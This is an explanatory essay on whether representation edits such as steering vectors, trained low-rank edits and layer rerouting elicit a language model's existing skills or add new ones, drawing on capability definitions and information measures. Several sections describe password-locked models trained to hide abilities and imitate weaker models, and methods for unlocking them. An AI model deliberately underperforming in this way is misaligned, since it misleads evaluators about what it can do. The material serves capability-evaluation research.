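# Does recombining a model's existing skills by editing its representations create a new capability?

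## Representation edits and the argument about new capability

Representation editing changes what a language model does by altering the numbers it computes while it runs. A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each word that might come next. People who want different behaviour from a model usually rewrite the prompt or fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that its stored parameters (its weights) change. A representation edit changes neither the prompt nor the weights. The technique grew out of interpretability research, the study of how models arrive at their outputs, and it requires direct access to the model's internals.

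Some representation edits make a model do things it never did when simply asked, apparently by combining skills it already had. Such an edit may be described as bringing out what was already there or, about as naturally, as letting the model do something new. The choice matters for judging capability spillover because researchers who publish such an edit have either exposed an existing ability or given people a new one. Capability spillover is the increase in what AI systems can do that results from research done for safety or understanding.

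### Layers and activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that consist mostly of a stack of layers. The model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer computes new vectors from those of the layer below, and a final step converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token. The vectors in between are the model's activations, or representations. The model computes new activations for each prompt, while its weights stay the same. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) ran its first experiments on GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers in each activation.

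A layer does not throw away the activation it receives; it adds to it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at the last token in a form that comes down to this:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ. The combined output of the layer's attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, is a(ℓ), and m(ℓ) is the output of a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. The activation is therefore a running sum, called the residual stream, and researchers can add an outside vector to it in the same way that a layer adds its output.

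The order of the layers matters too. Each layer has its own weights and normally runs once per token. If looking up some fact depends on weights in layer 10, an activation that is ready for the lookup only at layer 20 can't use them, because layer 10 has already run for that token.

### Three kinds of edit

The simplest edit adds a fixed vector:

h becomes h + αv

The vector v is a steering vector, and α scales it. To get v, Turner and colleagues run the model on "Love" and on "Hate", record the activations at a chosen layer, and subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They then run the model on a different prompt and add v, multiplied by α, at the same layer. In their example, the unedited model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, and the edited model continued it with a declaration of love. The method requires no training, but the experimenter has to search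 for a layer and a value of α that work.

Steering vectors can change which task a model performs as well as the mood of its output. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, prompts containing worked examples, such as a word and its opposite or a country and its capital. They took the ten attention heads that contributed most to the task, averaged each head's output across the prompts, and summed the averages into a "function vector". Adding this vector to prompts without examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. They describe the vector as triggering a procedure the model already has, rather than performing the task itself. One piece of evidence is that the effect drops sharply when the vector is added at a late layer, where few layers remain to execute the procedure. However, they scored only test words that GPT-J already got right with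 ten examples in the prompt, so the gain is over prompting without examples, not over the best that prompting can do.

A trained low-rank edit (representation fine-tuning) is more elaborate. *ReFT* (2024) gives its main version as:

h becomes h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R is a matrix with a small number of rows, r (for example, 4), which are perpendicular to one another and have length one. Multiplying the activation h by R gives r coordinates of h. Wh + b gives the target values for those coordinates, so the term in brackets, Wh + b − Rh, is the correction, and multiplying it by Rᵀ turns it into a change to the activation. After the edit, the r coordinates equal Wh + b exactly (because RRᵀ is the identity matrix), and the part of the activation perpendicular to the rows of R is unchanged. Training finds R, W and b from task examples with the desired answers, while the model's own weights stay frozen.

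Setting W equal to R reduces the formula to h + Rᵀb, which adds a fixed vector. A steering vector is therefore a special case of this edit, whose general form allows a correction that varies with the input. By the count in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), a steering vector for a model with GPT-2-XL's width would need 1,601 parameters, and a rank-4 edit would need about 12,800. These parameters are learned by training on answers, which could put a procedure into the edit in a way that subtracting "Hate" from "Love" hardly could.

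Rerouting brings in no vector from outside at all. The experimenter takes the activation that the model itself produced at a late layer k, puts it in place of the activation at an earlier layer j, and lets the computation run on from there:

h(j) becomes h(k), with j < k

Back-patching, described in *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier one, so the layers between them process it twice. This gives the model more layers in which to finish its computation, without new parameters or a change to the prompt or token position. The experimenter chooses only where to take the activation from and where to put it.

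### Eliciting, adding and the "elicitation overhang"

A woman who grew up speaking Portuguese works all day in English, but when a customer greets her in Portuguese, she replies in Portuguese. The greeting elicited an ability she already had. Her colleague knows no Portuguese and can reply only after months of lessons, which add a new ability.

An intervention can elicit a capability the model already has or add one it lacked. A capability here is something the model would reliably succeed at under stated conditions, rather than something it happens to do. One way to make this definition precise is the conditional analysis, a philosophical account that defines ability by what would happen if the agent tried.

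Turner and colleagues thought early on that edits would elicit things that prompts miss. In the October 2024 revision of their paper, they call the gap between what models can do and what anyone knows how to elicit from them an "elicitation overhang". Their example is a model trained on the writing of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. The model may well contain the machinery for both eloquence and mathematics. But nothing in its training text was both eloquent and mathematical, so a model that has learned that text accurately will assign eloquent mathematics a very low probability, and there may be no prompt that elicits it. An edit could perhaps activate both sets of machinery together. They did not think of this as teaching, and they doubted that activation engineering could give a model a new skill. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *What is representation finetuning?*, similarly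 concluded from the unexpectedly high scores of their trained edits that language models have "so much more power to be explored in their representation space".

Later evidence is mixed. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper, reports a test on models trained to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning was the best way to recover the capability without the password, prompting with examples worked moderately well, and activation steering was not effective. This counts against steering as a general method for recovering hidden capabilities. It is weaker evidence about whether steering can combine skills such as poetry and mathematics, because recovering the hidden capability did not require combining two skills.

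*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce. The possible prompts form a countable set, so the activations they can produce are a countable set of points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points has zero probability of reaching another. The paper extends the result to vectors computed from the model's own activations. It also shows that even if a vector is designed to match a prompt-produced activation at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next.

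The theorem is about internal states, and it builds on an earlier result that two different prompts almost never produce the same internal state. Yet different prompts often get the same answer from a model. The overhang idea requires that some outputs of a steered model be unreachable by prompting, and the proof does not show this.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that editing a model with function vectors and prompting it with correct examples pushed it towards the same answers through quite different activations. They tested past tenses in one model and Spanish translation in another. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large, respectively, as the typical change that the correct prompt caused at that layer. When scaled down to the size of that change, the vectors did almost nothing.

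### The four-premise argument

The puzzle about new capability comes from putting together four claims, each of which sounds reasonable alone.

1. The edit supplies no knowledge or procedure that the model lacked.
2. The edited model does a task that the unedited model does not do when asked.
3. Coming to do such a task reliably is gaining a capability.
4. An intervention that supplies nothing only elicits.

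If an edit satisfies the first two and works reliably, premises 1 and 4 imply that it only elicits the capability, so the model already had it. Premises 2 and 3 imply that the model gained the capability through the same edit, so the model did not have it before. The edit would then both add the capability and only elicit it, which the definitions rule out for the same capability under the same conditions. Either some premise is false, or the distinction between eliciting and adding fails.

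A model can fail a two-hop question, one that takes two facts to answer, even when it gives each fact correctly on its own. For example, a model answers John Lennon when asked who performed "Imagine", and Yoko Ono when asked for the spouse of John Lennon, but it completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" incorrectly. The model has one skill, f, that leads from a song to its performer, and another, g, that leads from a person to a spouse, but it does not produce g(f(x)). Chaining means using the output of one skill as the input of another. Biran and colleagues collected questions on which models fail in this way, and excluded those a model could guess, such as those where it says Yoko Ono in reply to "The spouse of Imagine is".

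Suppose a model fails a two-hop question because its activation encodes John Lennon only at a layer above those whose weights hold the facts about spouses. An experimenter sends that activation back to an earlier layer and lets the computation continue, and the model answers Yoko Ono. The experimenter added no weights and no facts about Lennon or Ono (premise 1), and the unedited model had failed the question (premise 2). If the same rerouting worked on two-hop questions in general, most people would say that the model had become able to answer them (premise 3). Yet the experimenter only reran some of the model's own layers, which looks like a clear case of bringing out what was already there (premise 4).

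Every premise can be disputed, even in this example. "When asked" could mean asking a single direct question, or it could include inviting the model to write out its steps, and the second question is much easier once the model has written down "John Lennon". "Reliably" should exclude results found by trying every pair of layers and keeping whichever one yields the answer the experimenter already knew. Premise 4 can be disputed because a box of flat-pack parts is not yet a table, and whoever assembles it arguably adds something without supplying any material.

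Premise 1 is partly an empirical matter, because an edit can raise a model's score just by pushing its output towards the wanted answer. Shih and colleagues tested for this. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one, then altered the internal representation of one written state without changing the text. If the edit only pushed towards some answer, the next move should make no difference to the result. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of test items in one version of the task and 91% in another, against about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they changed the move, the result changed to match. The edit therefore supplied a value, and the model performed the operation on it. A steering vector that pushed straight towards "Yoko Ono" would supply the answer itself, so premise 1 would be false of it.

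## What it means for a model to have a capability

According to premise 3, a model that comes to do a task reliably has gained a capability. This isn't true of people in general. A violinist with a broken wrist can't play for two months, and when the cast comes off she plays as reliably as before, but she already had the skill while she was injured. Whether the premise is true of edited models depends on what having a capability means for a model, which people who test models rarely spell out. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators treat test scores as measurements of capability, when a score is only evidence of it, and only given some theory of what being capable means.

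### The conditional analysis

Philosophers have long discussed the idea that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this idea to language models. They start from a simpler definition, which they think most machine learning researchers use: a model can do X if it reliably does X under some conditions. The word "reliably" excludes lucky successes. For example, their imaginary model UNIFORM ignores its input and picks every token at random. It will produce a correct proof extremely rarely, and this is no reason to say that it can do mathematics.

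Reliability isn't enough, though. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model will be right every time without adding anything. Harding and Sharadin therefore put a condition inside the definition:

A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, its outputs reliably succeed at X across instances of the task when aiming at X is the best explanation of those outputs.

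They use "trying" to mean aiming at X, and don't claim that models have intentions. They offer a behavioural test for it. The output should change when the experimenter changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when she changes something that doesn't. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but rewording "what is 23 + 34" as "what is the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The model that always outputs 57 fails because its answer stays the same when the numbers change. A model can pass the test and still give wrong answers, so trying is separate from succeeding. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail the test and measures how often the rest are correct.

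The background conditions are whatever affects the output without being part of the model, including the wording of the prompt, any worked examples and the method of choosing each token from the model's probabilities. The definition requires only one suitable set of conditions, so a model that fails on one prompt may still have the capability.

### Whether an edit changes the trying or the model

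If we ignore lucky answers, a model's success rate is a product:

P(success) = P(tries) × P(success given that it tries)

An edit can raise a model's score by changing only how many questions it attempts. For example, a model might attempt 20 questions out of 100 and get 18 right, then attempt 90 after an edit and get 81 right. It is right on 90% of its attempts both times. Another model might attempt 90 questions both before and after an edit, but go from 18 right to 81. Its score rises by the same amount, but the share of its attempts that are right rises from 20% to 90%.

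Harding and Sharadin sort familiar methods by whether they change how likely a model is to try a task or how likely it is to succeed when it tries. Worked examples in a prompt mostly get the model to try the intended task. Written-out reasoning makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Safety training mostly makes a model less likely to try harmful things. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) would call this a change in propensities, which it defines as a model's systematic tendencies to behave in particular ways. Todd and colleagues' function vectors seem to belong with worked examples, because Todd and colleagues used the vectors in place of examples and scored only words that the model already got right with examples.

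Rerouting on two-hop questions looks more like written-out reasoning if the unedited model was already trying to answer them. An experimenter could check whether it was trying by changing the song in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" to one by a different singer, and separately by rewording the original question. If the model's wrong answer changes with the singer but stays the same after the rewording, the model was probably trying and failing.

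Does an edit that improves success among attempts add a capability? Written-out reasoning has the same effect, and Harding and Sharadin count it as a background condition, so on their account it reveals a capability the model had anyway. Rerouting would get the same treatment if it were a background condition too. But they identify a model with its architecture and parameters, and treat a fine-tuned model as a new model. (They allow that if very little fine-tuning is enough, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the capability.)

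They don't discuss representation edits, and their criterion gives an awkward result for steering vectors. A steering vector doesn't change the stored parameters. But many networks add a constant, called a bias, to a layer's output, and the bias is a stored parameter. Adding the same vector v to that output at every token has exactly the same effect as adding v to the bias. Under their criterion, the same computation would therefore count as a background condition if the experimenter wrote it as an edit, but as a new model if she saved it in the weights file.

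Harding and Sharadin also propose a more flexible rule, under which the model includes whatever stays fixed across all its evaluations. A vector that someone switches on for one test is then a background condition, while the same vector built permanently into a product is part of the model. They accept that the boundary is largely a matter of convention. This seems right, but a convention about what counts as part of the model can't determine whether an edit gave the model anything new.

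Models that never try pose a further problem. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, but it seems wrong to say that it can produce hate speech. This is an old problem for the conditional analysis. Newer theories treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, but Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, find that these theories inherit some of the older analysis's problems.

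One fix is to require that some action leading to success be practically available. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by the probability that the model performs the action. By that measure, the eloquent mathematics that Turner and colleagues imagined would be practically unavailable to a model that is very unlikely to write it under any prompt. A steering vector might make it likely, so whether the model "can" write it depends on whether steering is allowed.

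### Knowing both halves of a task

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguishes two kinds of knower. One is a knower only because human beings are able to learn. The other has learned grammar and can use it whenever he wants, as long as nothing prevents him. Aristotle writes that the change when he starts to use it "ought not to be called teaching but something else". The philosopher John Bowin calls coming to know a "first transition" and starting to use what one knows a "second transition". Adding a capability resembles the first transition, and eliciting one resembles the second. The silent Portuguese speaker has made the first transition, while her colleague who would need lessons has not.

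Suppose a model correctly answers who performed "Imagine" and whom John Lennon married, but answers incorrectly when asked whom the performer of "Imagine" married. It is like the trained grammarian on each separate fact, but neither the grammarian nor the beginner is a close match on the combined question. The model doesn't need to learn another fact, as a beginner would, yet it fails when asked, while a grammarian who had merely been silent would answer correctly.

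A closer comparison is a woman who can multiply 47 by 86 on paper but not in her head. Giving her a pencil teaches her no arithmetic. Neither would a drug that let her hold enough digits in mind to do the calculation in her head for the first time. The drug would give her the ability to do mental multiplication of that size, but not the ability to multiply, which she already had. Rerouting is like the drug. If a model can already answer two-hop questions by first writing down "John Lennon", rerouting gives it only the ability to answer them without writing anything down.

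Philosophers also distinguish general from specific abilities. Someone may be able to hit a home run in general but be unable to hit one on the next pitch. Harding and Sharadin apply this distinction to a model in a product whose content filter deletes every harmful answer. The model keeps its general ability to produce such answers, which the filter "masks", but lacks the specific ability to produce them in that product.

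If a model fails the joint question because its activation encodes Lennon too late, it lacks the ability to answer in one pass, even though it has everything it needs to answer in two. This ability isn't masked, because there is no obstacle to remove. The experimenter has to provide a second pass through the layers that hold facts about spouses.

Jo and Wilson describe a way of modelling tests that makes the choice explicit. Each question has a list of required skills, and in one version (the "AND gate") a model needs all of them. For a two-hop question with skills f and g:

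η = S_f × S_g

S_f is 1 if the model has skill f and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for S_g. If η = 1, the model answers correctly unless it slips, which happens with probability s. If η = 0, it can only guess. If a model has both skills but fails 70% of the joint questions, s is 0.7 under the formula, which is oddly high for the probability of a slip.

One fix is to add a third skill, S_j, for joining the other two. An edit that repairs the failures would then have added a skill. Another fix is to keep two skills and attribute the failures to the test conditions, in which case the edit would have removed an obstacle. Jo and Wilson think that tests of AI need terms for conditions anyway, because models' errors shift systematically with phrasing, settings and context, whereas the standard theories treat errors as random. The scores are the same on both accounts, but the predictions could differ.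 If joining is a single skill, an edit chosen on questions about songs and spouses ought to also help with questions about books and birthplaces.

### Models with a known hidden ability

Nobody knows for certain what hidden abilities most models have. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding abilities themselves. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For example, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate a 1-billion-parameter model's poor answers to programming problems when the password was missing.

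On one definition, a model "exhibits" a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs, and "possesses" the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so. A reasonable prompt must not provide the capability. For example, it could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary. A model that hides its programming ability until it is given a password still possesses that ability, because the password brings it out and contains no programming advice.

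The locked model also counts as capable under the conditional analysis, because its attempts succeed with the password. This has little to do with whether it tries without the password. The experimenters wanted it to make real attempts at the task even then, so they trained the weak model to produce poor attempts for it to imitate. Without the password, the locked model may well pass the behavioural test for trying and still fail the task.

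Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the abilities by fine-tuning without the password. For tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A set of multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. These locks might have been superficial because the experimenters had added them to finished models, so they also trained small models from scratch to be locked, on a toy task of applying simple functions one after another. These models took two to four times as much data to unlock.

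Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers, was less dependable. When the locked model was imitating a model that was very weak at mathematics, it rarely produced a correct answer to reward, so reinforcement learning did poorly at eliciting the mathematical ability the locked model still had.

Steering also failed on the locked models in *The Elicitation Game*, where fine-tuning and, to a lesser degree, prompting worked. The experimenters had deliberately hidden the abilities, so the failure shows only that those vectors didn't bring them out at the layers and strengths tried, not that the abilities were missing.

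How much a failed edit tells us about some other model depends on how often the method works when an ability is present. Call this probability p, and suppose that the method never succeeds when the ability is absent. A failure then multiplies the odds that the ability is absent by:

1 / (1 − p)

If p, the chance that an edit reveals an ability the model has, is 0.9, a failed edit raises the odds that the ability is absent tenfold. If p is 0.1, the odds rise by only about 11%, so the failure is very weak evidence. *The Elicitation Game* gives a reason to set p low for steering on locked models. It provides much less evidence about p for abilities that nobody hid deliberately, and none about rerouting. Before treating a failed edit as evidence, an experimenter should show that the same method recovers an ability she knows the model has.

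### Combinations that edits reached before plain prompts

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied a case in which edits succeeded. They trained small diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They tested whether a model could draw a small blue circle, which it had never seen. The prompts were lists of numbers for colour and size.

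At intervals during training, they tried three ways of getting small blue circles. One was the plain prompt. Another was an edit to the model's internal version of the prompt, which they call h:

h′ = h + α h_blue − β h_large

This strengthens the "blue" part of h and weakens the "large" part. The experiments used four values each of α and β. The remaining method, "overprompting", left the model's internals unchanged and used a prompt specifying a more extreme blue than the one in the training images.

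With plain prompts, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. The edits worked in every run from about 6,000 steps. Park and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to combine colour and size by then, but took longer to connect this ability to ordinary prompts. As evidence, they put the fully trained model's prompt-processing module into earlier versions of the model. In some but not all runs, this produced small blue circles at about the same stage of training as the edits did.

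None of the methods worked before the change at around 6,000 steps, which is the most useful result for premise 3. If the edit alone could produce the small blue circle, it should have worked on earlier versions of the model too. So the edit relied on something the model had learned, which is a good reason to say that the edit elicited the ability.

It is a much weaker reason to think that edits can reach what prompts can't, because overprompting worked as early as the edits did and only plain prompts took longer. The experimenters also trained a model on photographs of celebrities that included men with and without hats but only hatless women. Edits produced women with hats, while plain prompts never did in 2 million training steps, but the comparison was again with plain prompts. Putting a hat on a woman or making a blue circle small also only combines two properties in one picture, whereas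 a two-hop question requires chaining.

### When the edit does all the work

An edit could make even an untrained network with random weights answer two-hop questions reliably. The edit would send the prompt to a second, competent model and overwrite the random network's last activation with whatever vector produces the right word. If any edit can be a background condition, the random network succeeds under some condition, and the simpler definition of capability leads to the absurd conclusion that it could answer these questions all along.

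The conditional analysis should exclude this case, because Harding and Sharadin added the trying condition partly to rule out "gerrymandered" conditions, such as a prompt that contains the answer for the model to repeat. But their behavioural test doesn't exclude it, because the edited network's answer changes when the song changes and stays the same when someone rewords the question, as the test requires. They warn that behaviour may not be enough and that evaluators may have to examine and intervene on a model's internal states. Intervening would help here, because replacing the random network's early layers with other random layers doesn't change the answers, which shows that those layers contribute nothing. Park and colleagues' edits, by contrast, stopped working on a less trained model.

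Rerouting is safer in this respect. Sending a random network's activations back through its own layers produces only more noise, unless the experimenter tries a huge number of routes and keeps one that happens to give the answer she wants.

Greenblatt and colleagues allow only prompts that don't provide the capability themselves, and we could apply the same rule to edits. It works well in extreme cases, where it excludes an edit containing a dictionary just as it excludes a prompt containing one. But it is circular in disputed cases, because it assumes we already know whether the edit provides the capability. To apply it there, we would need a separate measure of how much the edit contributes.

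The claim that a model can do X is incomplete until we specify which edits are permitted. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". For edited models, the protocol has to include the kind of edit, how much training went into it, and whether the experimenter chose it before seeing the test questions. It also matters who has access to the model. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their definition covers what people could exploit through prompts alone, but not what people with the weights could easily get by fine-tuning. For example, a model might be unable to answer two-hop questions in one pass without edits, but able to answer them when someone with the weights sends an activation from layer 20 back to layer 10.

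## How much information an edit adds

Measuring how much information an edit contributes would also help test premise 1, that the edit supplies no knowledge or procedure the model lacked. The natural unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A few bits can't hold a list of singers and their spouses, so if an edit contains only a few bits, the list must have come from the model.

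### Content, choices, labels and computation

An edit's content is the information encoded in its numbers, such as the answer in a steering vector that pushes the model directly towards "Yoko Ono". The experimenter also adds selection information, the bits needed to specify which edit to apply, where, how strongly and when. Labels (the correct answers to questions) can affect both. Training on labels shapes an edit's numbers, and an experimenter who tries many edits and keeps the one that gives the right answer has used the label to choose.

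Rerouting also adds computation. If an activation goes from layer 20 of a 32-layer model back to layer 10, the token passes through 42 layers instead of 32. The extra computation adds no information beyond the choice of route, because its result depends only on the prompt, the weights and that choice.

An edit can take up far more bits than the information the experimenter added. At 16 bits per number, a steering vector for GPT-2-XL takes up 25,600 bits. But anyone who has the model can rebuild Turner and colleagues' "Love" minus "Hate" vector from two tokens, a layer number and a strength. Naming two tokens from GPT-2-XL's vocabulary of about 50,000 takes about 31 bits, naming one of 48 layers takes 5.6, and naming one of, say, 16 strengths takes 4. The total is about 41 bits, and the rest of the vector comes from the model.

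The recipe for one of Todd and colleagues' function vectors is longer, because rebuilding the vector requires worked examples with their answers. A trained edit may have no short recipe. The rank-4 edit for a model of this width takes up about 205,000 bits and could contain a good deal of information that the model never had.

### Why rerunning layers can help without adding information

A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, limits what computation can do. Let X be some data, Y the thing we want to predict, and t any function of X:

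I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

I(X; Y) is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The inequality means that processing X can't increase the information it carries about Y. For rerouting, X could be the activation at layer 20, t the layers it goes back through, and Y the correct spouse.

This defence of premise 1 excludes very little. Mutual information assumes an observer who knows the joint distribution of X and Y and has unlimited computing power. For such an observer, the words "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" already determine the answer. They carry the same mutual information about the answer whether the model reading them has learned a million facts about marriages or none.

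Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure of information that depends on what the observer can compute. Their example is a message encrypted with a publicly known method. Someone reading the encrypted message learns almost nothing, but it has the same mutual information as the plain text with anything we want to predict, because an observer with unlimited computation could decrypt it.

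Their definition starts with a set V of the prediction rules that the observer can use. A rule assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave the correct one. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average loss that any rule in V achieves when it sees X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest without X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

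If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information and the inequality holds. If V is smaller, processing can increase it, as decryption does for a human reader. (V must also let the observer ignore X, so the usable information is never negative.)

Suppose that eight spouses are equally likely, so that the loss without the layer-20 activation is 3 bits, and that this activation identifies John Lennon. If the remaining 12 layers can't get from Lennon to Yoko Ono and still spread their probability evenly over the eight spouses, the activation has no usable information for them. If rerouting reduces the average loss to 1 bit, the activation has 2 bits of usable information. The mutual information between the activation and the spouse is 3 bits both before and after rerouting.

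Xu and colleagues describe decrypting a message as computation that creates usable information, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) likewise treats computation as a source of information for observers with limited resources. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes computation as making existing information more usable without creating any. They disagree more about what to call "information" than about what happens during decryption.

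For premise 1, this means that a model can improve by 2 bits per question without receiving 2 bits from outside. Whether the model could already use that information depends on V. If V contains only what the last 12 layers can do in one pass, rerouting made the information usable. If V allows a second pass through earlier layers, the information was usable before the edit. Choosing V is the earlier question of which conditions to permit. We can calculate the usable information for a given V, but that doesn't settle which V to choose.

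### Counting the choice of layers

The data processing inequality applies only if the person choosing t doesn't look at the answer, Y. An experimenter who chooses t after seeing Y can pass information about Y through her choice.

A 32-layer model has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs of a later source layer and an earlier target layer, so specifying one pair takes log₂ 496, or about 9 bits. A researcher who chooses one pair and uses it on 1,000 questions adds about 9 bits in total, less than a hundredth of a bit per question. If she instead uses the answer key to choose a new pair for each question, she can add up to 9 bits per question, or about 9,000 bits in total.

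Using the answer key to choose a route lowers her loss by at most 9 bits. To check this, suppose the best route gives "Yoko Ono" a probability of p. Someone without the answer key could run all 496 routes and average their predictions, though this would take much more computation. The average gives "Yoko Ono" a probability of at least p/496, so its loss is at most log₂ 496, or about 9, bits higher than the best route's.

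It often saves less. If k of the 496 routes give the right answer, picking one of them takes only log₂(496/k) bits. With 124 working routes, that is 2 bits. If every route works, the choice adds no information, because a random pick would also give the right answer.

Yet 9 bits per question is enough to produce impressive results by chance. Suppose each of the 496 routes has a 1% chance of giving the right answer by luck, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁴⁹⁶, or over 99%. With a 0.1% chance per route, it is still 39%. Real routes aren't independent, because they share most of their computation, but an experimenter can measure the effect directly by running the same search for a wrong answer, such as some other singer's spouse, and seeing how often a route produces it. Back-patching experiments need this control whenever the choice of layers varies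 by question.

Choosing when to apply an edit also adds information. If a second model decides at each token whether to add a vector, its yes-or-no decisions over 500 tokens can carry up to 500 bits.

### Excess description length

Counting options is harder for a trained edit, which may contain thousands of numbers. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of how much a model absorbs from its training data. They designed it to tell whether fine-tuning elicits a capability the model already has or teaches a new one.

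Train a model on n examples in order, and record its loss on each example before it learns from that example. Call these losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. Then let L be the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. The excess description length is:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has trained a model and wants Bob to have an identical one. Both start with the same untrained model and the same training procedure, and Bob has the questions but not the answers. Alice sends the answers one at a time, using the current model's predictions to compress them, and both train on each answer before she sends the next. The higher the probability the model gives an answer, the fewer bits it takes to send. She sends ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ bits in total. Even with the finished model, Bob would need about L bits for each new answer,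 so n × L of the total measures what training left unpredictable, and the rest measures what the model absorbed.

Suppose the losses on five examples are 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the final loss L is 0.5 bits. Alice sends 8 bits, and n × L is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 bits, so the EDL is 5.5 bits. The first example contributes 3.5 of these bits, and the last two contribute none.

Random labels are a useful check on EDL. If the answer to each question is one of four letters drawn at random, a well-calibrated model has a loss of 2 bits per question both before and after training. It may memorise the training answers, but they don't help with new questions, so the EDL is zero. Donoway and colleagues report that EDL fell to nearly zero in their experiments when they shuffled the labels.

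Eliciting and teaching should produce different patterns as the training set grows. When training elicits a capability, the total EDL is small compared with the improvement, and EDL per example falls steadily because the first few examples produce most of the improvement. When training teaches a capability, the total is large and EDL per example may rise before it falls.

A toy model shows what causes the rise. A task has 100 separate concepts, the model learns each from one example, and learning a concept reduces the loss on its questions by 3 bits. After 20 examples, EDL is only about 0.26 bits per example, because most test questions concern concepts the model hasn't learned. EDL peaks at about 0.9 bits after roughly 179 examples and falls back to 0.3 after 1,000, when nearly all the examples repeat concepts the model has already learned. This gives no reason to expect the rise in a model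 that had learned all the concepts beforehand.

Donoway and colleagues say that experiments on several model families matched these patterns. In one intervention, they taught a model multiplication before a task that used it, and the information needed for the task fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This result is good evidence that EDL detects relevant prior knowledge, since the experimenters controlled whether the model had it. *Bits That Count*, a conference paper that applies EDL to tasks from arithmetic to science questions, similarly reports that a few bits in a single example can often bring a model to a large share of its best performance.

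The measure has limits, several of which Donoway and colleagues state. EDL depends on the training procedure, so the same model and data can give different values at different learning rates. It measures improvement in prediction but can't distinguish understanding the task from finding a superficial pattern. Their analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning, and the toy models are much simpler than real learning. Learning an answer's format can also look like learning the task, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself.

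EDL doesn't apply directly to a steering vector made by subtraction or to a fixed route, because neither has a series of training steps. For routes, we could treat the choice of route as what is learned. The learner begins with equal weight on all 496 routes and shifts weight towards those that predict well. By the averaging argument above, its total loss exceeds the best single route's by at most about 9 bits. If it ends up predicting as well as that route, its EDL should also be at most about 9 bits, which agrees with the simpler count.

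### How small a trained edit can be

A cruder way to limit the information an edit adds is to train very few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, reports how much of the performance gap between an untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one this recovers. For example, if the untuned model scores 40 and the fully fine-tuned one scores 80, a small edit that raises the score to 60 recovers half the gap.

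Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. These counts are upper bounds on the number needed, since a better choice of parameters might do the same with fewer. The paper calls the relationship a "potential route" to telling elicitation from teaching, which is appropriately cautious.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Their method changes a weight matrix W as follows:

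W becomes W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the largest components of W, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many layers can share. This edits the weights rather than the representations, but it has a similar effect because it adds an input-dependent correction to each adapted layer's output.

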